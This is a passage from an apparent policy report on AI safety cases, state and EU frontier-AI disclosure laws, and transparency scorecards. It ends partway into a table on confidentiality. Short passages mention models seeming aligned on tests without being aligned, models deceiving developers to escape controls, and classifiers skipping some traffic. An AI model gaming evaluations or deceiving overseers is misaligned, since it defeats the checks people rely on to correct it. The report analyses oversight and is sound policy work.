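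People who write safety cases may also suffer from confirmation bias. Because their job is to show that a system is safe, they are likely to search harder for evidence that supports this belief than for problems. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

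Anthropic's argument from its experience with earlier models has a similar weakness. That experience is evidence, but it becomes less relevant as new models gain abilities the old ones lacked. Anthropic recognises this when it warns that models may change suddenly with scale.

Timing can make the bias worse. Anthropic was already using the models covered by its August report, so judging the risk unacceptable would have meant admitting that it was already taking that risk. However, the report does describe a separate review before internal deployment. OpenAI's guidelines require a safety case before a run starts or continues, when stopping is easier. Even then, a company that has reserved the computers and announced its plans will want to go ahead.

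OpenAI's dissent reports are a sensible response, because they make it someone's job to find what is wrong. They would be more convincing if the dissenter had enough time, access to the raw evidence and no stake in the run. OpenAI also holds the senior leader of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incidents, and counts safety in performance reviews. These measures give leaders a reason to want an accurate case, but may discourage them from reporting small incidents.

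Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report with reviews by Anthropic staff outside the writing team and by METR. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised the concern that training might have improved the models' performance on alignment tests without making them better aligned. The criticism was useful, though a model's review is weak evidence of whether similar models can be trusted. A company could also address thezvi's objection to Claim 7 by asking people outside the team to invent threat scenarios and keeping them secret until the team had finished designing its mitigations.

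Even with these measures, an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its argument is good enough, whereas in nuclear power and aviation a regulator can reject the operator's argument. Giving the decision to an outside body would reduce bias more than another internal review would, but that body would need enough expertise to challenge the developer's evidence.

If-then rules don't avoid the problem either, since the "distortive pressures" at Anthropic arose under its old if-then rules, when staff had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. A written argument at least lets outsiders compare a developer's claims with later events. For instance, if an incident shows that one of Anthropic's models has strong covert capabilities, readers will know that the company has to reconsider its claims about mitigations as well as those about the model.

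## What do laws require developers to disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose how they manage severe risks. The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide most of what it contains. The EU's rules are more demanding. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must explain to officials why the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable, although the public may see only a summary.

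### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

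The law covers only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The hospital attacks in the earlier example would probably not qualify, because each cost $20 million and human criminals were directing the model. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about ransomware.

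A large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. These include setting capability thresholds and testing models against them, applying mitigations based on the results, and reviewing whether those mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The topics cover risks, mitigations and decisions, but the developer has to describe only its procedure. It could probably comply by explaining that a committee reviews all mitigations before release, without naming the threat each one addresses or how much risk may remain.

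The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes its promises enforceable. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain threshold without a weapons filter, a developer that releases one anyway breaks the law. The developer can change the framework without anyone approving its justification, as long as it publishes the justification and the new version within 30 days.

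When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and "other steps" the developer took under its framework. Mitigations are not listed separately, so they would have to appear among the other steps. A developer might therefore summarise its test results in full without making clear which safeguards it adopted in response. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

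A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" would not need one while it stays inside the company. For models used internally, a large developer must instead send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't read them.

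Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This definition is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer has no duty under this law to report a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

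SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. As worded, the ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the required documents. For example, a developer could break the law by claiming that its weapons filter screens all traffic when it skips a tenth, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but a court could find it unreasonable to make such a claim without checking the filter's coverage.

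Employees who manage the risk of safety incidents can take their concerns to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and the law prohibits the developer from retaliating. This protection matters because employees are often the only people who can compare what the developer publishes with what it does.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the penalty applies. One such fine would matter little to the largest developers, though a public finding that they had misled people about a catastrophic risk could harm them much more.

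### New York and Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of the Act with wording from California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

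The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same definitions and ten topics as SB 53, but it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. This wording gives officials some basis for rejecting a vague framework, whereas a Californian developer could argue that a brief description of its approach is enough. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

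New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask developers which mitigations address each risk, which the Act does not require them to disclose. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no whistleblower protections like California's.

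Illinois followed with a law on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it is somewhat unclear when the first reports are due.

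Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy.

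The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. How much the audit achieves depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, the auditor can ask for their results. If it promises only that senior staff will consider the risks, the auditor may be able to confirm little more than that a meeting took place. The auditor does not have to decide in either case whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

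The audit could still reveal misleading claims, because the ban on false statements appears in the same part of the Act as the framework requirements. An auditor checking compliance with that part should therefore also compare the developer's public claims about its safeguards with its internal records. Illinois otherwise follows California closely but uses New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. It also requires developers to provide machine-readable risk summaries, which would make it easier for researchers to compare many models.

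According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together have created a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. A company could in theory withdraw from Illinois to avoid an audit, but if other states copied the requirement, avoiding it would mean giving up a large market.

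### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The EU also counts more kinds of harm than California does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, lists infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental damage as examples. The hospital attacks would be much more likely to qualify under the EU's definition than under California's.

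Outside experts wrote a code of practice that details how providers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Providers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) sets out what a developer has to do at each stage of managing a risk.

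The developer first writes a framework that describes and justifies how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally bases this decision on measurable tiers of model capabilities. It must describe the mitigations it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. For every risk it identifies, it then develops scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

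Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a *safety margin* for errors in its assessment. The margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do and for attackers who get around safeguards. In the hospital case, a developer with a limit of 2 successful attacks a year and an estimate of 1.45 would have to consider whether the gap is wide enough, given how uncertain the number of attempts is. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add mitigations and assess the risk again before it proceeds.

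The developer reports all this to the European Commission's AI Office in a *Model Report*, normally before putting the model on the market. The report must contain "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

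Other parts of the Model Report let officials examine the evidence. The developer compares the risk when its mitigations are in place to the risk from the model at full capability, and describes each safety mitigation and its limitations. For each relevant test, it reports how it ran the test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities and, where possible, how humans scored on it. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. An official might be able to tell from those samples whether a model scored low on a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

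A developer must update a Model Report when something, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable, materially undermines the justification. It must usually also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. If its model is involved in a serious incident, the developer must report this within two days of learning of it for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

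The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except for any that national security laws require. Developers must publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave commercially sensitive information out of these summaries. Developers don't need to write a Model Report for a model they don't put on the market, although their commitment to proceed only when risks are acceptable also applies to development and use.

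The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How the laws compare

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and code) |
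|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| On risks | Approach to thresholds; summaries of assessments and results | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California, in machine-readable form | Scenarios, likelihood and severity, relevant test results |
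| On mitigations | How the developer applies them and reviews their adequacy | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California | What each does, how it meets the code, its limitations |
| On the link between them | A description of the procedure | A description of the procedure; officials may add requirements | A description of the procedure | A justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable |
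| Who sees it | The public; a state office for internal use and incidents | The public; a state office for internal use and incidents | The public; a state agency for internal use and incidents | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Who checks it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Yearly independent auditor and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

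The EU's code comes closest to requiring developers to explain how a model's risks and mitigations justify the decision to release it. In the hospital case, a developer that follows the code would report the model's risk both at full capability (10 successful attacks a year) and with the filter running (1.45), and explain why it considers the second figure acceptable. It would also name a condition that would change that judgment, such as the filter stopping fewer than 89 percent of the attempts it screens. Under SB 53, the same developer could describe how it reviews its safeguards and summarise its test results without connecting the two.

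But the code lets the developer choose its own criteria for acceptable risk and express its estimates in words alone. Because the code sets no numerical limit, an official who disagrees must show that the criteria or the reasoning is inadequate. The full argument goes to the AI Office, so a Californian who wants to examine a developer's safeguards may learn more from a published US framework than from the stronger EU document.

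A developer can meet several sets of rules with one framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might look like, drawing mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53. A company that published a framework this detailed in California would be legally bound to follow it there, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep the published version short. OpenAI already has one document for the new laws and another for its own decisions, so readers need to check which one a promise appears in.

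### Should developers write their own rules?

Legislators can make each developer publish a policy and follow it, or they can set safety standards themselves and have officials test models against them. California, New York and Illinois chose published policies. The EU's code requires much more reasoning from developers, but it also lets them set their own risk criteria.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, which legislators can use to write better rules later. After work on the report ended, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined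 OpenAI.

The commitments that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 give some support to this view, since they would probably have taken longer to change if they had been law. Critics could reply that a law should be harder to drop than a company's own policy.

SB 53 has so far produced more evidence for officials than for the public. Incident reports and summaries of internal use are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until January 2027. That report may be very short because the law covers few companies and defines incidents narrowly. A short report could mean that little went wrong, or that what went wrong didn't meet the definition.

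One objection is that a law against breaking promises gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to stopping 95 percent of attacks in an outside test, and another commits only to "appropriate" safeguards. If both stop 90 percent, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though their models are equally well protected. Supporters can answer that published frameworks let customers, journalists and rivals see which company promised less. This does put pressure on companies to promise more, but the pressure is weakest on a company whose customers don't care, while a minimum standard would apply to both companies.

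Critics also argue that SB 53 relies on developers' claims without verifying them. The Act gives no official the power to test a model or inspect a developer's safeguards, although Singer and colleagues describe its approach as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they may lawfully report that none did. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement for outside checks in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's original bill had a similar requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition.

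Under the Act, a developer that lies risks a lawsuit, and an employee who knows about the lie can report it. These indirect checks work best when someone inside the company has noticed the problem. They are much less useful if a filter has a gap that nobody has found, or if everyone on the safety team sincerely believes a mistaken argument. The ban on false statements would not apply to a reasonable mistake, but an independent tester could find the gap in the filter.

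Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Illinois's audits go some way towards this, but they check compliance rather than test whether safeguards work. The argument from evidence is good, but it depends on somebody checking the evidence. Otherwise the next law will rest largely on what companies believe about themselves or want others to believe.

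Setting standards is also difficult. Legislators would have to decide which tests count and what results are good enough, even as models become too capable for the existing tests. Developers can also train a model for a test they know in advance, perhaps without making the model safer in use. Officials would need experts who could challenge a developer's staff, and the power to update standards quickly. Aviation and nuclear regulators built up this expertise over decades, and the designs they regulated changed much more slowly than AI models do.

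Disclosure requirements have been easier to pass than stricter rules. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. For example, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. The laws therefore change little for a developer that already publishes a detailed framework. They matter more for companies that published little, and for any company that might later want to stop publishing.

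Government testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary for developers. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Interest in testing grew after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software flaws by itself. The White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. Testers in a voluntary scheme may have no power to delay a release, even if they find a serious flaw.

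### Proposals in the US Congress

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding the state laws it considers cumbersome with a light national law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a short federal statute could end most of the duties described above.

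By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

These bills differ in how far they go beyond disclosure toward government control. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities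 grow.

Evaluators inside a company could check whether a filter runs on all the traffic its developer claims. No US law currently gives an official that job. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, outsiders would have to rely until well into 2028 on what developers publish, the state laws and, from January of that year, the auditors in Illinois.

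## How much do developers disclose now?

Most major AI developers disclose which risks they have considered, but few publish evidence that their mitigations work. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, nine of 13 companies disclosed their risks, five disclosed which mitigations addressed which risks, and three disclosed how well the mitigations worked. Two other scorecards, one for safety frameworks and one for safety practices in general, found similar gaps. All three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a high score is weak evidence that a company manages its risks well.

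### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues scored the 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics from training data to whistleblower policies. They looked at each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered public information with some help from an AI agent.

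Two team members scored every item independently. They agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more. Their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

On risks and mitigations, fewer companies qualify at each step:

| What the company discloses | Companies | Who drops out at this step |
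|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Its mitigations | 8 | Meta |
| Which mitigations address which risks | 5 | DeepSeek, Google, Writer |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 | Amazon |
| How effective its mitigations are | 3 | AI21 Labs |
| A test of its mitigations that outsiders can repeat | 0 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |

Wan and colleagues included the mapping because, without it, outsiders can't easily tell why a company adopted a mitigation or test whether it addresses a relevant risk. Google, for example, listed its risks and mitigations, but an outside tester would have had to work out which mitigations addressed which risks.

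To get credit for a repeatable test, a company has to publish the code and prompts it used. IBM did this for its risk tests, but no company did so for tests of its mitigations. Holding some of this back may be reasonable, since prompts that got past a weapons filter would help an attacker. That reason is weaker for ordinary harms, and it doesn't explain why ten companies published no measure of how well their mitigations work.

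Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four published results of risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help people sue the company. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, and five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that named no outside evaluators.

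Some of the rules for credit are strict. Google gets no credit for risk tests, although Reed and colleagues found biology results in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because the indicator requires a company to publish its results when it releases the model, so a later report would not count.

### Did transparency get worse?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

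But Wan and colleagues also changed the test, introducing 55 new indicators, keeping only nine unchanged, and making several of the others harder. Previously, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) therefore advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the years.

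The group of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 with scores between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. The drop in participation is a sign of declining openness that doesn't depend on the choice of indicators.

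### Scores for safety frameworks

A December 2025 study scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The study scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

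Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. The median score for mitigations against loss of control was 6 percent.

The researchers chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing AI companies with one another is more useful. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score just over 50 percent, nearly three times the median. So most companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices that others already use.

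Copying other companies' best practices would help least with risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and measuring whether mitigations work. A company that combined all of those practices would score only 28 percent on risk analysis, compared with 75 percent on governance. Finding a good way to estimate how much risk remains is much harder than copying a rival's committee structure.

The study covers only what companies promise in their frameworks. A company could therefore score well by making detailed promises that it ignores, or score badly because its framework is vague, even if its staff are careful. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, a difference that came mainly from Meta's more explicit threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's more discretionary language. The organisation that ran the study had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which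 came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and much broader. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies across 37 indicators, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by letter in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged these grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

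The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), and adds the July grades in the three areas closest to risk disclosure.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | B- |
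| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still disclose much more than other developers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that only these three, out of seven companies, reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta has since run more tests. But Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, four of the nine companies in the 2026 index, still had not published a safety framework.

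The reviewers found three gaps that even the leaders share. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm, on its flagship model in the index. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, reporting that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

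The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main finding. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet its framework's grade rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models. A framework can therefore become more informative while committing the company to less, and a single grade can obscure the weaker commitments.

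### How current the scores are

The transparency index appears to have no 2026 edition yet. Since its last edition, the companies have replaced all the frontier models it scored, and California's disclosure law has taken effect. Anthropic now maps threat models to mitigations in its risk reports and has replaced the framework that the December study scored. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, and Meta has published more on how it identifies risks.

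The 2025 figures therefore probably understate what some companies disclose today. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of how many companies map their mitigations to their risks, so it is hard to tell whether the companies that disclosed least have improved too. xAI seems to have become less open. In 2026 it failed for the first time to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

### What the scorecards measure badly

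IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history. It earned every point for training data and computing power, and disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. A model that cheap probably poses few of the severe risks that Anthropic and OpenAI have to deal with, so IBM's score is not evidence that it can manage them.

Only ten of the 100 indicators directly concern risks and the mitigations built into the model. IBM scores nine out of ten on these, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, and Google three. OpenAI comes seventh on the full index but ties for second on these ten indicators. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, comes second overall but scores only four out of ten. Ranking the companies by total score therefore gives the wrong order for risk disclosure.

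Yes-or-no scoring hides large differences in quality. Suppose one company publishes a long study in which its filter stops 95 percent of attacks, and another publishes a brief test in which its filter stops 20 percent. If both meet the minimum standard for the indicator, each gets one point. The second company deserves credit in a transparency index for being honest about a bad filter, but its users are much less protected.

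The Future of Life Institute's letter grades allow finer distinctions but depend more on personal judgement. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ on risk assessment between December and July. Readers can't tell whether the companies' testing got worse, the experts became stricter, or a new panel member changed the average.

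Letter grades can also make a small change look important. OpenAI fell from C+ to C overall because its score dropped by 0.03.

Some indicators also have little to do with risk management. The institute records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still be completely open about its own models. Other parts of the index cover military contracts and harm to children. Including these indicators makes the overall grade a poor guide to disclosure.

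Graders are limited mostly to what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about their security.

Graders may not see everything that is public. Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of the AI agent. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent had found relevant information that they had overlooked. They had also found information that the agent missed, and some of what the agent found was irrelevant. Still, if specialists with weeks to search can miss this much, a customer or journalist has little chance of finding it all.

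### Writing for the graders

Companies that know which indicators they will be scored on can write documents to address them. In 2024, Wan's team asked companies to report on the same 100 indicators as the year before, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. These disclosures accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

Before the 2025 index, researchers looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights, and found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now disclose their security measures, some of them because they were asked to for the index.

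A company may do only the minimum needed to earn the point. It could add a column to its system card that names a mitigation for each risk, without testing whether any of them work, and get the same credit for its mapping as a company that had thought hard about it. The effectiveness indicator partly addresses this, since the first company would have no results to report, but that company could then run an easy test and publish the results. Changing the indicators makes this harder, but it also makes scores from different years less comparable.

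### What a score can support

A zero on the transparency index is more informative than a point, which shows only that the company published something that met the standard. Every company, including those that had not submitted a report, saw its provisional scores and had a chance to respond. A company that still had no point for mapping its mitigations to its risks therefore probably had not published an adequate mapping, though its staff may have known how the two correspond.

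Scores can also support comparisons on a single question within one edition. For example, the 2025 scores suggest that OpenAI disclosed more than Google about the effectiveness of its mitigations. The five-point gap between Anthropic's total of 46 and Google's 41 is too small to support much of a conclusion, because the companies' responses alone changed scores by almost twice that much on average.

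None of the scorecards can show that a particular model is safe to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in practice. A hospital choosing between two models would do better to look up the individual indicators, read the documents behind them, and check for newer versions. If a developer still hasn't explained which safeguards protect against the misuse that worries the hospital, the hospital can ask before it signs a contract.

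## What must stay confidential, and can independent reviewers make up for it?

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information from the public, such as details of attacks that still get past their safeguards. Independent reviewers can examine this information in private and publish their conclusions. METR has done this for Anthropic since 2025, and in 2026 it publicly disagreed with the company on two important points. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so reviewers only partly make up for secrecy.

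### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing some details would help people misuse a model. If a developer published the prompts that got past its weapons filter, anyone could copy them. But results help attackers much less than methods do. Knowing that a filter stopped 95 percent of attacks in a test would hardly help anyone get past it.

Publishing a weakness is also usually safe once the developer has fixed it. While Anthropic's weapons classifiers were skipping contractors' chats, a public notice would have shown a malicious contractor how to avoid them. Once the classifiers were running on those chats, Anthropic could safely describe the gap. Software companies handle security flaws in much the same way, publishing the details after a fix is available.

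Trade secrets are a broader reason for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A rival that knew how Anthropic divides its computing power among the stages of training could copy the approach without running the experiments behind it. Anthropic also has a safety argument for this secrecy, since details that help other developers go faster could add to the risk from all of them. That may be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers of a redacted document can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

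Protecting trade secrets rarely justifies withholding whether a safeguard works. A developer can publish a filter's coverage and test results without explaining how it trained the filter. Trade secrets also lose value quickly because the field moves fast, so a developer could publish many of them after a year or two.

Legal liability is a weaker reason for confidentiality. If a company records that its model could help someone make a weapon, anyone who later sues the company can use that record as evidence. But the public gains nothing when a company avoids paying for a harm it knew about, and the same record can help a company that took sensible precautions. The main problem is that a company might test less because it fears lawsuits. California's law reduces this problem slightly because its ban on false statements exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, but people can still sue under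 other laws.

Staff may also write less candidly if they expect journalists and lawyers to read their work. OpenAI's dissent reports, for example, are useful only if employees are willing to be blunt about a colleague's safety case. If OpenAI had to publish them all, dissenters might tone down their objections or raise them only in conversation. Aviation has a similar problem, and for decades American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports so that other pilots can learn from them. An AI developer could likewise keep drafts and names private and publish the main objections with its answers. The need for candour doesn't justify withholding test results, such as a filter's block rate, because those results don't depend on how frank staff are.

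### Who can safely see what

A developer doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. Noam Kolt and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts. With the public as a fourth audience, the scheme could work like this:

| Information | Who can safely see it | Why not everyone |
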